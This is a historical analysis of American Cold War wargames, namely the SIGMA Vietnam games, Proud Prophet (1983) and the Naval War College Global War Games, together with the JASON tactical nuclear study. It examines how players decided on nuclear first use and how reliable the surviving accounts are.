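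The 1964 games turned to Vietnam itself and tested whether bombing the North would make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. By September 1966, when the agency ran SIGMA I-66, large American forces were already fighting there and the players had to manage a de-escalation. The 1967 games were about negotiating a settlement. Teams negotiating a ceasefire have very little reason to discuss nuclear weapons, unlike teams deciding how far to escalate.

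Most of the games had both working-level and very senior players. In a letter released under the title *War Games* (1964), Richard Helms of the CIA told General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the agency's director, John McCone, expected to join him on Blue's senior policy team for SIGMA I-64. SIGMA II-65, which was played by colonels and generals, was an exception.

The number of SIGMA games is uncertain. The Hoover Institution counts ten, which seems to include SIGMA I-63, but a 1966 bulletin from the agency lists SIGMA I-63 as a game on Indonesia and Malaysia that the agency cancelled before play. Ambassador William Sullivan nevertheless remembered taking part in it, and said it ended in an imaginary 1970 with 500,000 American troops stuck in Vietnam and draft riots at home. He may have been thinking of another game in the series.

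The catalogue of Hoover's wargaming archive has an entry for the *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*, but the entry describes the Berlin game of September 1961, which the archive also lists separately. Anyone who counted games from the catalogue would count Berlin twice and leave out the Laos game.

### SIGMA I-64

SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. Its scenario opened on 15 June with the enemy capturing an American airman, which revealed how deeply the United States was already involved in the war. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, called such a capture "a high probability" in his comments on the game. Charles Klusmann, a navy pilot, was captured in Laos on 6 June, nine days before the scenario's opening date.

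SIGMA I-64 probably had two moves. The catalogue entry for the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* gives that number, although one of its subject tags puts the game among those with three or more. The entries for SIGMA II-65 and SIGMA I-66 have exactly the same tags, so someone seems to have applied one set to the whole series. That set includes the word "nuclear", which therefore can't show that players in any particular game discussed nuclear weapons.

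Blue also represented South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and China had its own team. The organisers wanted to test a gradually increasing bombing campaign and see whether it would bring in the Chinese army, as the advance towards the Chinese border had in Korea in 1950.

The bombing achieved little. The Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day from the North, which six small army trucks could carry. According to later accounts, the United States committed a projected 500,000 troops and the communists still won. Schneider and Ganz quote the game's director as saying in 1964 that the North "could absorb any quantity of punishment" while keeping up its pressure on the South, but that comment was about raids South Vietnam could carry out at the time, not American air power as a whole.

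In SIGMA I-64, nuclear weapons came up in some form, and the recorded reason for not using them was that they had no military use. Pauly classes this reason as "practicality" in his count of the reasons players gave across 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Ludvik points out that SIGMA I-64 is the only game in which practicality appears alone, without any recorded concern about retaliation, precedent, reputation or ethics. He takes this as a sign that practicality alone can prevent nuclear use.

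That may be right, but one game is weak evidence for it. Ludvik does not quote the passage or name the speaker. Somebody may have proposed a nuclear strike during a move and lost the argument, or a player may have remarked afterwards that there had been nothing to hit. The first would be much stronger evidence of restraint. A player who thinks a weapon is useless also has no need to mention other objections to it.

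### SIGMA II-64

The agency held a second game, SIGMA II-64, from 8 to 17 September 1964, a month after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which the United States reported North Vietnamese attacks on its destroyers. The game was partly a test of Walt Rostow's argument that bombing could work by discouraging the North from supporting the insurgency, even if it did not destroy the North's ability to do so.

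Blue's players included McGeorge Bundy, McCone, General Curtis LeMay, John McNaughton and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense. General Earle Wheeler, who had been army chief of staff in the April game, now took part as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. China no longer had a separate team and was played by Red, which Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, pushed towards Chinese aims. Henry Rowen played Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-64 final report* is public, but redactions hide most of the players' roles, so it is difficult to tell who made which arguments about nuclear weapons.

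The senior policy teams met on the afternoons of 10, 15 and 17 September. A real coup attempt in Saigon interrupted Bundy's part in the game.

The organisers raised the nuclear question before any player did. They asked Blue's policy team to consider whether to accept Nationalist Chinese troops, whether to mobilise for war, and whether to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

In the first session, the scenario began on 12 April 1965. Blue ordered a partial mobilisation and sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, three more divisions to Thailand and two carrier groups to the area. The commander of American forces in the Pacific asked for authority to use tactical nuclear weapons in extreme cases, but did not get it. The request was realistic, because that same September the real Pacific Command issued a plan for stopping a large-scale Chinese attack that included an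 annex on nuclear operations.

Red avoided a direct clash and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government. The Viet Cong shelled airfields the Americans were using, while a Chinese division moved into North Vietnam and three more went on alert. Blue then called up six more divisions. Control ruled that Blue's air offensive had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's list.

By the end of that day's play, Control had ruled out both the entry of Chinese troops on Red's side and Blue's use of nuclear weapons.

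In the second session, Blue mined Haiphong harbour and bombed airfields, bridges and factories, but men kept moving south. Red scored a propaganda success by leaking to the world's press that the United States might use nuclear weapons. On 24 May in the game, the enemy ambushed and overran an American battalion in Laos.

By 17 September, in the third session, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and a bombing campaign against selected targets in China. American troops faced a Chinese division in northern Laos. Blue's members disagreed about using nuclear weapons against Chinese targets, including China's nuclear facilities. The air strikes Blue directed against China were conventional.

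SIGMA II-64 therefore counts as a game without first use, but it is poor evidence that the players would have refrained on their own. The commander's failed request shows a decision against nuclear use. Control's ruling shows only what the umpires would allow, and it is unclear how long that ruling lasted. The argument about Chinese targets suggests that Blue thought the option was open again by the end, and the similar ruling against Chinese troops evidently did not keep American and Chinese forces apart. If Control would have blocked a nuclear strike at every stage, the players had no free choice about nuclear use and the game should not be counted.

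In April the players had thought nuclear weapons useless. Five months later, with a wider war and several of the same people on the Blue team, some of the team were apparently willing to use them on China. Play stopped while Blue was still escalating, so nobody knows how another session would have gone.

The American officials who chose Red's leak must have expected foreign opinion to turn against the United States merely for considering nuclear weapons. This shows that they thought nuclear use would be politically damaging, though not that they personally thought it was wrong.

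### The later games

The Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA II-65 at the end of July 1965, as the American ground war was growing. The results went against the view of General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, that killing enemy troops faster than the North could replace them would end the war. Published summaries mention no discussion, threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The summaries are very short, so the lack of any mention of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that nobody raised the subject. It is better evidence that nobody detonated one, because even a short summary would probably mention that. Even less is known about SIGMA I-65, played that May.

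The 1966 games started from scenarios unusually favorable to Washington. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* covers a senior game played from 13 to 22 September, in which North Vietnam, weakened by famine, agreed to wind down the war. About 100,000 Viet Cong were still in the South at the end. In SIGMA II-66, Ho Chi Minh secretly offered to end hostilities in return for a halt to the bombing, an American withdrawal and free elections. Control judged that the Viet Cong had won.

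More than 100 people took part in the two games of 1967, which ran at the same time. Both began with North Vietnam offering to negotiate if the United States stopped bombing, but the Red teams had different secret instructions. In SIGMA I-67, Red planned to use the talks to gain ground. A Red player said afterwards, "We had no good faith whatsoever." Blue decided to resume bombing if the talks failed, and Control then introduced a congressional resolution that forbade attacks on Red while the talks continued. In SIGMA II-67, Red's army was in bad shape and its allies were losing interest. The two sides got as far as agreeing to internationally supervised elections.

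In SIGMA I-67, China is mainly a difficult ally of North Vietnam. It threatened to stop its military aid, slowed Soviet supplies crossing its territory and put two divisions on the Vietnamese border. The most serious American threat in the published summaries of either game is to resume conventional bombing.

| Game | Dates | Opponent | Nuclear weapons discussed | Nuclear weapons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
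| SIGMA I-64 | 6–9 April 1964 | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong; China as a separate team | Yes; no military use | No |
| SIGMA II-64 | 8–17 September 1964 | North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and China | Yes; request refused, later dispute over targets in China | No |
| SIGMA II-65 | 26–30 July 1965 | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong | Not mentioned in published summaries | None reported |
| SIGMA I-67 | 27 November–7 December 1967 | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong | Not mentioned in published summaries | None reported |
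| SIGMA II-67 | 27 November–7 December 1967 | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong | Not mentioned in published summaries | None reported |

The 1966 and 1967 games probably do not belong in a count of nuclear decisions. Their players argued about truces, troop withdrawals and elections, and no team faced a battlefield defeat that a nuclear weapon might have prevented.

### Was it true that nuclear weapons had no military use?

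The players' view in SIGMA I-64 depended partly on Control, the umpires who decided how well bombing worked. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. According to Schneider and Ganz, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also criticized the games, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. If the critics were right, the umpires may have persuaded the players that heavier weapons were pointless when they were not.

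Some officials took the results seriously. In 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior why the administration was considering air attacks on the North after a wargame had shown that they would not work. Ford says in *The US Decision to Go Big*, a CIA history, that policymakers ignored wargame outcomes that did not support their plans.

A better check comes from a secret study that did not depend on umpires. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the government, studied the military consequences of using tactical nuclear weapons in the war. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, assumed that the war would stay in the region and not lead to a strategic nuclear exchange. They considered nuclear strikes only on military targets, including those in North Vietnam. They left moral judgments aside and tried to avoid political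 ones. The work took only three man-months, and they called almost all their conclusions tentative.

Their main finding was that the enemy offered few suitable troop targets. A nuclear weapon can destroy a large body of men in the open, but the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese moved in small groups under forest cover and were hard to find. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flying at 180 knots made eight sorties over units and vehicles and spotted none. A slower plane found 31% of its targets. Canisters of small conventional bombs were more cost-effective than nuclear weapons against troops in the open.

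Supply routes were a better target, though only temporarily. A few hundred large weapons could block the mountain passes and trails by blowing down trees across them. But the North could cut new trails, and, as Dyson and colleagues noted, "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day. They expected a substantial fraction of the trails to reopen within a month or two.

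Replacing the whole conventional bombing campaign against the North's supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year, or roughly eight a day. Each weapon would replace about 12 conventional sorties.

Bridges, airfields and missile sites were good targets for nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes could quickly have put the North's ten remaining airfields out of action. So "no military use" was an exaggeration if meant literally. Dyson and colleagues supported the narrower claim that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it used them alone, and would leave it much worse off if the enemy replied in kind.

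In *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, Kucia writes that the study concluded that nuclear use offered "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost". But Dyson and colleagues used those words to describe an opinion that most experts already held, usually by intuition, which they then tested and confirmed. Because the opinion was already common, it is quite plausible that officials in SIGMA I-64 sincerely believed it.

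The same argument is simpler in SIGMA II-64, where conventional bombing had already destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the list and the insurgency continued. A nuclear weapon could have destroyed those targets faster, but the North would still have needed only a few truckloads of supplies a day.

### Why other wargames made nuclear weapons look better

Dyson and colleagues also criticised earlier military wargames at RAND and the Research Analysis Corporation, a research centre that worked for the army. Players in those games fired many nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, mostly at concentrations of troops. In two games from the army's OREGON TRAIL project, each strike caused about 100 enemy casualties on average.

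The study concluded that such games exaggerated the weapons' effectiveness, mainly because the campaigns were so short. Large forces fought intense battles within a few days and so presented excellent targets. The way the games worked made it "impossible to stage a long and indecisive campaign". Dyson and colleagues estimated that any of these games, played over a longer period, would have ended in stalemate, with the enemy retreating into the forest and each new nuclear strike achieving less.

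These games apparently existed to measure what nuclear weapons would do to an army. If so, their designers had decided in advance that the weapons would be used, as in a scripted exercise, and the strikes do not count toward the base rate of nuclear use in political-military games. The games are still relevant because a game's time scale can affect whether nuclear weapons look worth using. The control team in a SIGMA game could move the clock forward by weeks, so players could see bombing fail slowly. In a battle that lasted three days, the same officials might have found a nuclear strike much more attractive.

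China mattered because its army, if it advanced in the open, would have offered the kind of target that the Viet Cong did not. Dyson and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that American nuclear weapons could defeat a Chinese invasion force that fought with massed troops, armour and artillery, although this would take at least several hundred strikes. They noted that experts disagreed about whether using nuclear weapons would still bring no net benefit if China openly entered the war with large ground forces.

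When Control in SIGMA II-64 ruled out the entry of Chinese troops, it temporarily removed the situation in which tactical nuclear weapons would have been most useful. The argument that nuclear weapons were militarily useless is strong for a guerrilla war, but weaker for the larger war Blue was drifting into by the third session.

### Restraint against an opponent without nuclear weapons

North Vietnam could not answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, so the SIGMA games are a useful comparison with the Berlin games, in which Soviet retaliation was an obvious reason for caution. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, an essay on the real war, describes Vietnam as a good place to look for a nuclear taboo, partly because American officials saw a parallel with Korea, where the United States had also held back despite having a near-monopoly of nuclear weapons. The real campaign included B-52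 raids, napalm and crop-destroying chemicals, so a general reluctance to cause destruction cannot explain why it stayed conventional. Nor can it explain why SIGMA II-64 stayed conventional, since Blue bombed every target on its list.

Fear of retaliation remained even though North Vietnam had no nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union could have supplied one or entered the war itself. China tested its first nuclear weapon a month after SIGMA II-64, which was set in 1965, so attacking Chinese territory carried a risk that attacking North Vietnam did not.

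Dyson and colleagues assessed the danger to American forces in Vietnam if the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with nuclear weapons. By 1967 those forces were concentrated in 14 bases, with about 70 target areas packed with men and equipment. A coordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, fired from just outside the bases, would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight there. The enemy would have struggled to mount such an attack because the smallest known Soviet warheads weighed around 1,000 pounds, and carrying weapons south on foot might have taken months. But even a few weapons could have caused extremely high casualties. The Soviet Union could have supplied a sustained campaign without straining its stockpile, while China could have provided only enough weapons for sporadic attacks over the next few years.

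The players of 1964 probably had not thought this through in such detail, and Ludvik's account of SIGMA I-64 does not show them mentioning it. But they generally feared a wider war, and the organisers had built that fear into the games by making Chinese intervention a central question. A player who worried about China had a reason for restraint close to deterrence, even though the country he was bombing could not retaliate.

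The 1964 games are therefore decent evidence that officials could refrain from using nuclear weapons even when they faced no nuclear-armed opponent on the battlefield, but they are poor evidence of a nuclear taboo. The players also had a practical reason not to use the weapons in Vietnam and could expect political damage if they did. A game would need a target that only nuclear weapons could destroy, and little risk of a wider war, to separate a taboo from those reasons. The dispute over China's nuclear facilities met at most the first condition, and Blue had not settled it when the game ended.

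## Proud Prophet, June 1983

Players used nuclear weapons in Proud Prophet, a game held at the National Defense University in Washington from 13 to 24 June 1983. According to the fullest published account, NATO used them first, firing low-yield artillery shells, and the war then escalated until about half a billion people were dead. SIGMA II-64, by contrast, ended with the Blue team still arguing about whether to use nuclear weapons.

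The Defense Department has released the game's official after-action report, but with heavy redactions. Most of the detail comes from Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age*, a 2022 interview of Phillip Karber by the Polish scholar Albert Świdziński, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, chronicled the game, and Karber helped create and run it. Frank Jones (2026), a retired Pentagon official who taught at the US Army War College, combined their accounts in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article for the college's online journal War Room.

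These accounts are weaker evidence than the SIGMA files. Bracken and Karber were at the game, but Bracken published his book 29 years later and Karber gave his interview 39 years later. Langewiesche reported secondhand, and if he relied on Karber, their agreement adds very little evidence.

### How the game came about

Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's first secretary of defense, inherited a debate about how to meet the Soviet Union's growing strength in central Europe, and Pentagon officials and outside experts were offering him competing strategies. General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggested that he create a small group to help him compare them. Weinberger hired Karber, a defense analyst, to set it up at the National Defense University as the Strategic Concepts Development Center.

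Thomas Schelling came up with the idea for the game. According to the War Room article, he had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara opposed it. Schelling did run his Berlin games for Kennedy's officials in 1961, so McNamara was presumably objecting to something larger, perhaps a game in which he would have to play himself. In November 1981 Schelling met Weinberger and General Jones to discuss a game that would test the existing war plans, above all those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. The secretary and the chairman would take part in person.

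Weinberger agreed but wanted his part kept secret. He thought the players would behave differently if they knew about it, and he worried that a press leak would alert the Soviet Union at an already tense time. So Karber sat in for Weinberger, and Ray Sitton, a retired air force lieutenant general, sat in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman. Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions in secret.

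That arrangement makes the story hard to check, because most of the players could not have known about it. Karber could have, and he is probably the story's main source. The Hoover Institution's archive entry on the game describes a smaller role, with issues that interested Weinberger going into the scenario and design through Karber's centre. This is consistent with Weinberger secretly taking part but does not establish that he did. The game ran round the clock for twelve days while Weinberger had a department to run, so he must have left many decisions to Karber, his stand-in. When a published account has Weinberger ordering a strike, the order may have been Karber's.

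Preparation took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game about mobilising industry. Several hundred people took part in the main game, compared with about 45 on the three teams of SIGMA I-64. They came from the armed services and their reserves, the Joint Staff, the CIA, the State Department and the unified and specified commands, the headquarters that would have run a real war and carried out the plans used in the game. According to the Hoover Institution, many of those commands sent teams, and each service chief nominated an officer.

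Schelling directed Control. The Red team, which included Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Blue had NATO's existing strategy, MC 14/3, and a modified but realistic version of the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war.

MC 14/3 set out three stages. In direct defence, NATO would try to stop an attack at the level of fighting the enemy had chosen. If that failed, NATO would move to deliberate escalation, raising the violence in steps, up to limited nuclear strikes, so that Moscow would see where the war was heading and stop. The last stage was general nuclear response, which meant massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, "as required", cities and industry. The second stage could work only if Moscow took a small nuclear strike as a warning and heeded it.

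### From Bonn to general nuclear war

The War Room article bases its account of how the war unfolded on Karber and Langewiesche and does not cite the after-action report for any part of it.

The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to identify the attacker, then put its forces on the defensive along the whole West German border. It is unclear whether the Red team chose this attack or Control wrote it into the scenario.

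The Warsaw Pact then invaded. NATO's line held, but only barely in the north, towards the Netherlands and Belgium. The Soviet side attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons to reduce air attacks on its tanks. Two kinds of weapon of mass destruction were now in use, but neither side had used nuclear weapons.

Blue crossed the nuclear threshold when Warsaw Pact forces began to break through. Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, which makes this tactical first use by the American side. Karber's account does not give the number of shells or their exact targets, though the obvious targets were the troops breaking through. This step matters most for a count of first use, and there is some reason to trust Karber on it. He sat in for the secretary, so he was in a position to know, and he had no evident motive to invent a story in which his own side started the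 nuclear war.

The Soviet side, Red, replied with similar weapons, aiming to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. So Red treated the American shells as part of the battle rather than an invitation to stop, and looked for the most useful next target.

After that exchange the front stabilised. Blue had got what it wanted in a narrow military sense, and this was the best chance to keep the nuclear war limited. Instead both sides escalated to longer-range theatre nuclear weapons and wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across western and central Europe, with Poland suffering especially badly. The account does not make clear which side escalated first, or why. Both sides used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other.

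Strategic weapons were then used against military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad. Nearby cities also suffered. The war spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia, but the account doesn't specify what happened there. The article describes the continental United States and the "European Soviet Union" as still untouched at this point. Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were both Soviet territory in Europe, so the phrase probably means the Soviet heartland. The strikes on the two bases still count as strategic use.

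Blue had now gone through the first two stages of NATO's strategy, and Weinberger ordered the third.

Karber is also the source for the claim that the Soviet side answered limited strikes with massive retaliation, which does not fit the sequence above. There, Red first replied in kind, both sides then escalated together, and the American secretary of defense ordered the massive strikes. Karber may have meant the theatre exchange, which was destructive. The difference affects the lesson. If Red responded massively to a few artillery shells, the game suggests that a limited strike sets off an all-out reply at once, but if both sides escalated step by step, the danger lay in having another step ready each time the last one failed to end the war.

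The figure of half a billion dead is hard to assess because none of these accounts explains the calculation behind it. Roughly a billion people lived in the United States, the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe in 1983, so if most of the deaths were there, about half the population would have died. That is not absurd for an attack on cities with the arsenals of the time, but the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude.

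### One war or many?

Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) gives a very different version, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*. In that version, the players worked through a series of nuclear wars in two weeks. Some wars began with an American pre-emptive attack and others in panic during a crisis, but all ended in total destruction.

| | War Room, from Karber and Langewiesche | Jacobsen, quoted by Milan |
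|---|---|---|
| Wars played | One | Many |
| Start of nuclear use | NATO shells fired during a Soviet breakthrough | Varied, and pre-emptive in some cases |
| Countries involved | NATO and the Warsaw Pact, spreading to Asia | With and without NATO nuclear forces, Britain and China |
| Damage | Western Europe and Poland ruined before the final order | The United States, Russia and Europe destroyed |
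| Deaths | Half a billion | At least half a billion at once, then most of the survivors |

These versions lead to very different counts of first use. One continuous war counts as a single game with first use, but if there were ten separate wars and all of them went nuclear, someone could record ten games and claim a first-use rate of 100%.

Proud Prophet was probably played as one war rather than several. The after-action report has a single calendar for the game, and twelve days of round-the-clock play fit exactly between 13 and 24 June. (The War Room article also describes play "over seven weeks", which cannot be real time if play lasted twelve days without a break, but may be the length of the war inside the game.) It would also be difficult to replay a war many times in a fortnight with several hundred people if NATO needs four days just to identify a germ attack.

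Jacobsen's list of scenarios may still have some basis. She writes that the secretary of defense called the chairman on a red phone every day to discuss scenario ideas from Schelling. They may have talked through alternatives that nobody played out in full. Over four decades, people could also have confused the trial run and the mobilisation game with the main event. Even if the players did work through all the scenarios, some would not belong in a count, because players cannot decide on first use in a scenario that opens with an American nuclear attack.

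Jacobsen attributes the uniformly terrible endings to Bracken, so it matters how he recounts games. The first chapter of his book, which Macmillan has put online as *Game Changer*, narrates a crisis between Israel and a nuclear-armed Iran in close detail, down to a remark by one member of the Israeli team. Bracken tells the reader that the story is a "generic synthesis of several games". It ends with Iran stepping back before anyone detonates a weapon, so he does not make every game end in catastrophe. But when a writer combines several games into one story, people who retell it may mistake a single game for several.

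Bracken also believes firmly in wargaming. He thinks games are harder to rig than official studies, and that the best insights often come up over coffee and then get watered down in the official write-up. If he is right, his memory of the conversations at Proud Prophet may be more valuable than the report, but nobody else can check it.

### Were the players choosing, or carrying out a plan?

Schelling's Berlin games rarely came near nuclear use, despite the umpires' provocations. Proud Prophet, played twenty-two years later with Schelling in charge of Control, escalated to all-out nuclear war. The Berlin teams could avoid a war, and usually did, but in Proud Prophet a war was under way before anyone had to decide about nuclear weapons, because the point was to test NATO's defences and the Red team was working from Soviet war plans. The game therefore provides very little evidence about how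 likely a war was to start. It is much better evidence about what might have happened once NATO was losing one, a situation the Berlin players almost never faced.

The other big difference is that MIT's players argued for what they personally thought the United States should do, while Blue in Proud Prophet had a strategy that already named nuclear escalation as the next step if conventional defence failed. The organisers had spent eighteen months preparing to test how that strategy worked, and much of the test would not have happened if Blue had refused to use nuclear weapons. That could push the players towards nuclear use even if nobody ordered it.

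This puts Proud Prophet somewhere between an MIT game and a scripted exercise like IVY LEAGUE 82. The War Room article calls it a free-play game, and MC 14/3 left the decision to use nuclear weapons to political leaders. On that description the game is eligible, but it would have to be removed from the count if the redacted pages contained a rule requiring Blue to follow the three stages.

The plan's influence does not make the result unrealistic, however, because a real secretary of defense at war would have had the same plan in front of him and officers whose job was to carry it out. Frank Jones sees this as the danger, since leaders on both sides did not want a nuclear war but got one by following existing strategy. Players in the Vietnam games had no comparable doctrine for using nuclear weapons when bombing failed, which may be part of the reason they didn't use them.

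Proud Prophet also fits poorly with John Emery's argument about RAND's games, that realistic roles and consequences make players feel the weight of a decision and hold back. Few games can have been more realistic, since it used real war plans, real command staffs and, apparently, the real secretary of defense. Bracken writes in *Game Changer* that fear is the overriding mood he has seen in nuclear crisis games, including those of the Cold War, and describes it as the stress of making a wrong choice and "losing cities". If the players of Proud Prophet felt that fear too, it did not stop the Blue team from firing the first shells. But Bracken was generalising, and no published account records what the Blue team felt at the time.

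### Did the game change American policy?

Bracken is the main source for the claim that Proud Prophet turned Washington away from limited nuclear war. According to the War Room article, he reports that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or found that they did not match what American forces could do, and rejected them immediately. These included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. They had also assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, but in the game it did not.

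As the game's chronicler, Bracken was well placed to hear such reactions. Readers cannot check them against the released report, because the findings and their "real world implications" are missing from it. The article does credit the report with the lesson that a signal that seems plain to the sender can easily confuse the receiver. That sounds like a finding, which seems to conflict with the statement that the report provides none, and it may come from one of the other accounts.

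Officials could also reject an idea after a game without changing a war plan. MC 14/3 remained NATO's strategy until 1991, and the alliance kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Five months after the game, the United States began to deploy new Pershing II and cruise missiles in western Europe. NATO had decided on the deployment in 1979, so it does not show what Weinberger thought in the summer of 1983, but it hardly suggests that the US government had given up on nuclear war in the European theatre. Secret targeting guidance may have changed without any public sign. A memorandum in which Weinberger dropped a particular option and gave the game as his reason would be strong evidence, but the article does not cite one.

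Elsewhere Bracken gives a different main lesson for Weinberger, that officials were "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because they did not understand its dynamics. This claim is more modest and easier to believe. A secretary could conclude from a game that his department needed to prepare better for crises and still want a limited nuclear option in the plans.

The central lesson Frank Jones draws from Red's refusal to stop, that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, is also doubtful, because the Red team was American. The refusal shows that American experts on the Soviet Union disagreed with the assumptions in American strategy, which was useful for Weinberger to learn, but it cannot show what Soviet leaders would have done.

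Finally, opinion had begun to move before June 1983. In 1982 McGeorge Bundy and McNamara, who had both served under Kennedy and Johnson, publicly proposed that NATO give up first use. Reagan said that April that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, partly as an alternative to relying on the threat of retaliation. The Pentagon published Weinberger's annual report for fiscal year 1984 a few months before the game. An essay on the report in The New York Review of Books described fairly serious criticism of Reagan's defence policies in Congress, among allies and in world opinion. It also found that the essential principles of those policies were the same as those of earlier administrations.

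More pressure followed in the autumn, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and NATO held its exercise Able Archer 83 at a time of great tension. Proud Prophet may well have strengthened doubts that Weinberger already had. But there were so many other causes that a later change in tone cannot be credited to the game without better documents. Policymakers had also largely ignored discouraging wargame results before, in the SIGMA games.

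### What one game adds to a count

On the available evidence, Proud Prophet counts as one eligible game in which Blue made tactical first use of nuclear weapons. It falls outside the 26 games Pauly studied, which end in 1972. It refutes any claim that American professionals never crossed the nuclear threshold in free play, and its players were at least as senior and well informed as those who held back over Vietnam.

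Proud Prophet was a single game, so it cannot show how often players in such games crossed the nuclear threshold. A single game with nuclear use is consistent with players using nuclear weapons in one game in twenty or in every game.

Frank Jones, Jacobsen and Langewiesche wrote about Proud Prophet because it ended in catastrophe, so the game was not chosen at random. They would have had much less to write about if NATO had lost some ground, asked for a ceasefire and kept its nuclear shells in storage, and no one might have requested the file from the archive.

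## Other games and exercises from 1979 to 1988

Proud Prophet was one of several large American games about a war with the Soviet Union in these years. The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played one every summer from 1979. One side or the other used nuclear weapons in each of the first three, but the accounts of the next three describe no nuclear use. Nuclear strikes also occurred in NATO's staff exercises and RAND's computer simulations, but the planners or programmers had decided beforehand whether they would occur.

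### The Global War Games

The Naval War College called its series the Global War Games. By the mid-1980s each game lasted three weeks and brought more than 300 people to Newport, according to the Naval Submarine League's *In the Global War Games*. Each side had a national command, which discussed whether to use nuclear weapons.

The college published two histories of the series. *Global War Game* (Hay and Gile, 1993) covers the first five games, and *Global War Game 2nd Series* (Gile, 2004) covers those of 1984 to 1988. The details below come from a forum user, lordroel (2016), who transcribed the accounts of the first six games and replaced the teams' colours with the names of countries. Another user found a sentence that named the wrong country, so the attributions need checking. Those for first use are sound, because the weapons fired and the ships lost fit the sides named. The transcription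 stops at 1984, so the count omits the last four games.

| Year | First use | First target | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Soviet side | Two American carrier groups | The Soviet side |
| 1980 | Soviet side | Open sea off Japan, as a warning | The Soviet side, or possibly the scenario |
| 1981 | American side | Bases in the Soviet Union | The American side |
| 1982 | None | – | Both commands discussed nuclear use |
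| 1983 | None | – | Both commands discussed it and saw no benefit |
| 1984 | None described | – | Not stated |

The accounts attribute each decision to a country or its national command. They do not name the players responsible or record when Control stepped in.

In a 1979 game, American anti-submarine forces began sinking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Soviet side treated this as an attack on its strategic reserve and responded with tactical nuclear weapons, destroying the battle groups of the carriers Kitty Hawk and Nimitz. The American side had some difficulty choosing a target for its reply and settled on a group of Soviet warships in the Norwegian Sea. Neither side used nuclear weapons again. The difficulty suggests that players argued about the American reply, but the account gives no similar detail about the Soviet decision to use nuclear weapons first.

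The organisers of that game scripted the land war in Europe instead of playing it out in detail. In their script, NATO stopped the Soviet advance and then counterattacked, so the American side never faced the kind of breakthrough that led Blue to use nuclear weapons first in Proud Prophet.

The 1980 game is harder to score. The Soviet side, which wanted to dominate Eurasia, launched conventional attacks and set off three nuclear air bursts off the east coast of Japan to frighten Japan into neutrality. The American side then sent B-52 bombers to make a nuclear attack on Aden, from which Soviet aircraft had flown to destroy a supply convoy. It did so partly because of a false report that the bursts off Japan had destroyed American units. The bursts are best counted as Soviet first use because they were meant to coerce an American ally, but someone who doesn't consider a warning shot over water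 an attack on an opponent might attribute first use to the Americans.

It is also unclear whether a player chose the air bursts. They came at the very start of a war that the organisers had set up with elaborate scenarios, so they may have been part of the script. But the account calls them an "unusual but very effective move", which sounds more like a player's idea.

Several countries contributed to the escalation that followed. Soviet aircraft destroyed four carrier groups with nuclear weapons. China, which was fighting Vietnam, exploded a nuclear weapon over Haiphong harbour. Vietnam hit four Chinese targets with weapons from the Soviet Union, China struck Soviet sites, and the Soviet side replied with a major nuclear attack on China. Umpires often speak for third countries in games like this, and if they did so here, they were responsible for part of the nuclear war. Play stopped on the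 fifth day of the war, after the American side used the hotline to threaten an attack on the scale of the SIOP.

The 1981 game has the clearest sign of a deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union was trying to seize the Turkish Straits, and most of NATO and the Warsaw Pact stayed out of the fighting. After Soviet forces sank two carriers in the Mediterranean, the American side concluded that it could either withdraw or escalate. It fired nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles at bases in the Caucasus and the Soviet Far East. This was strategic first use because the bases were on Soviet soil.

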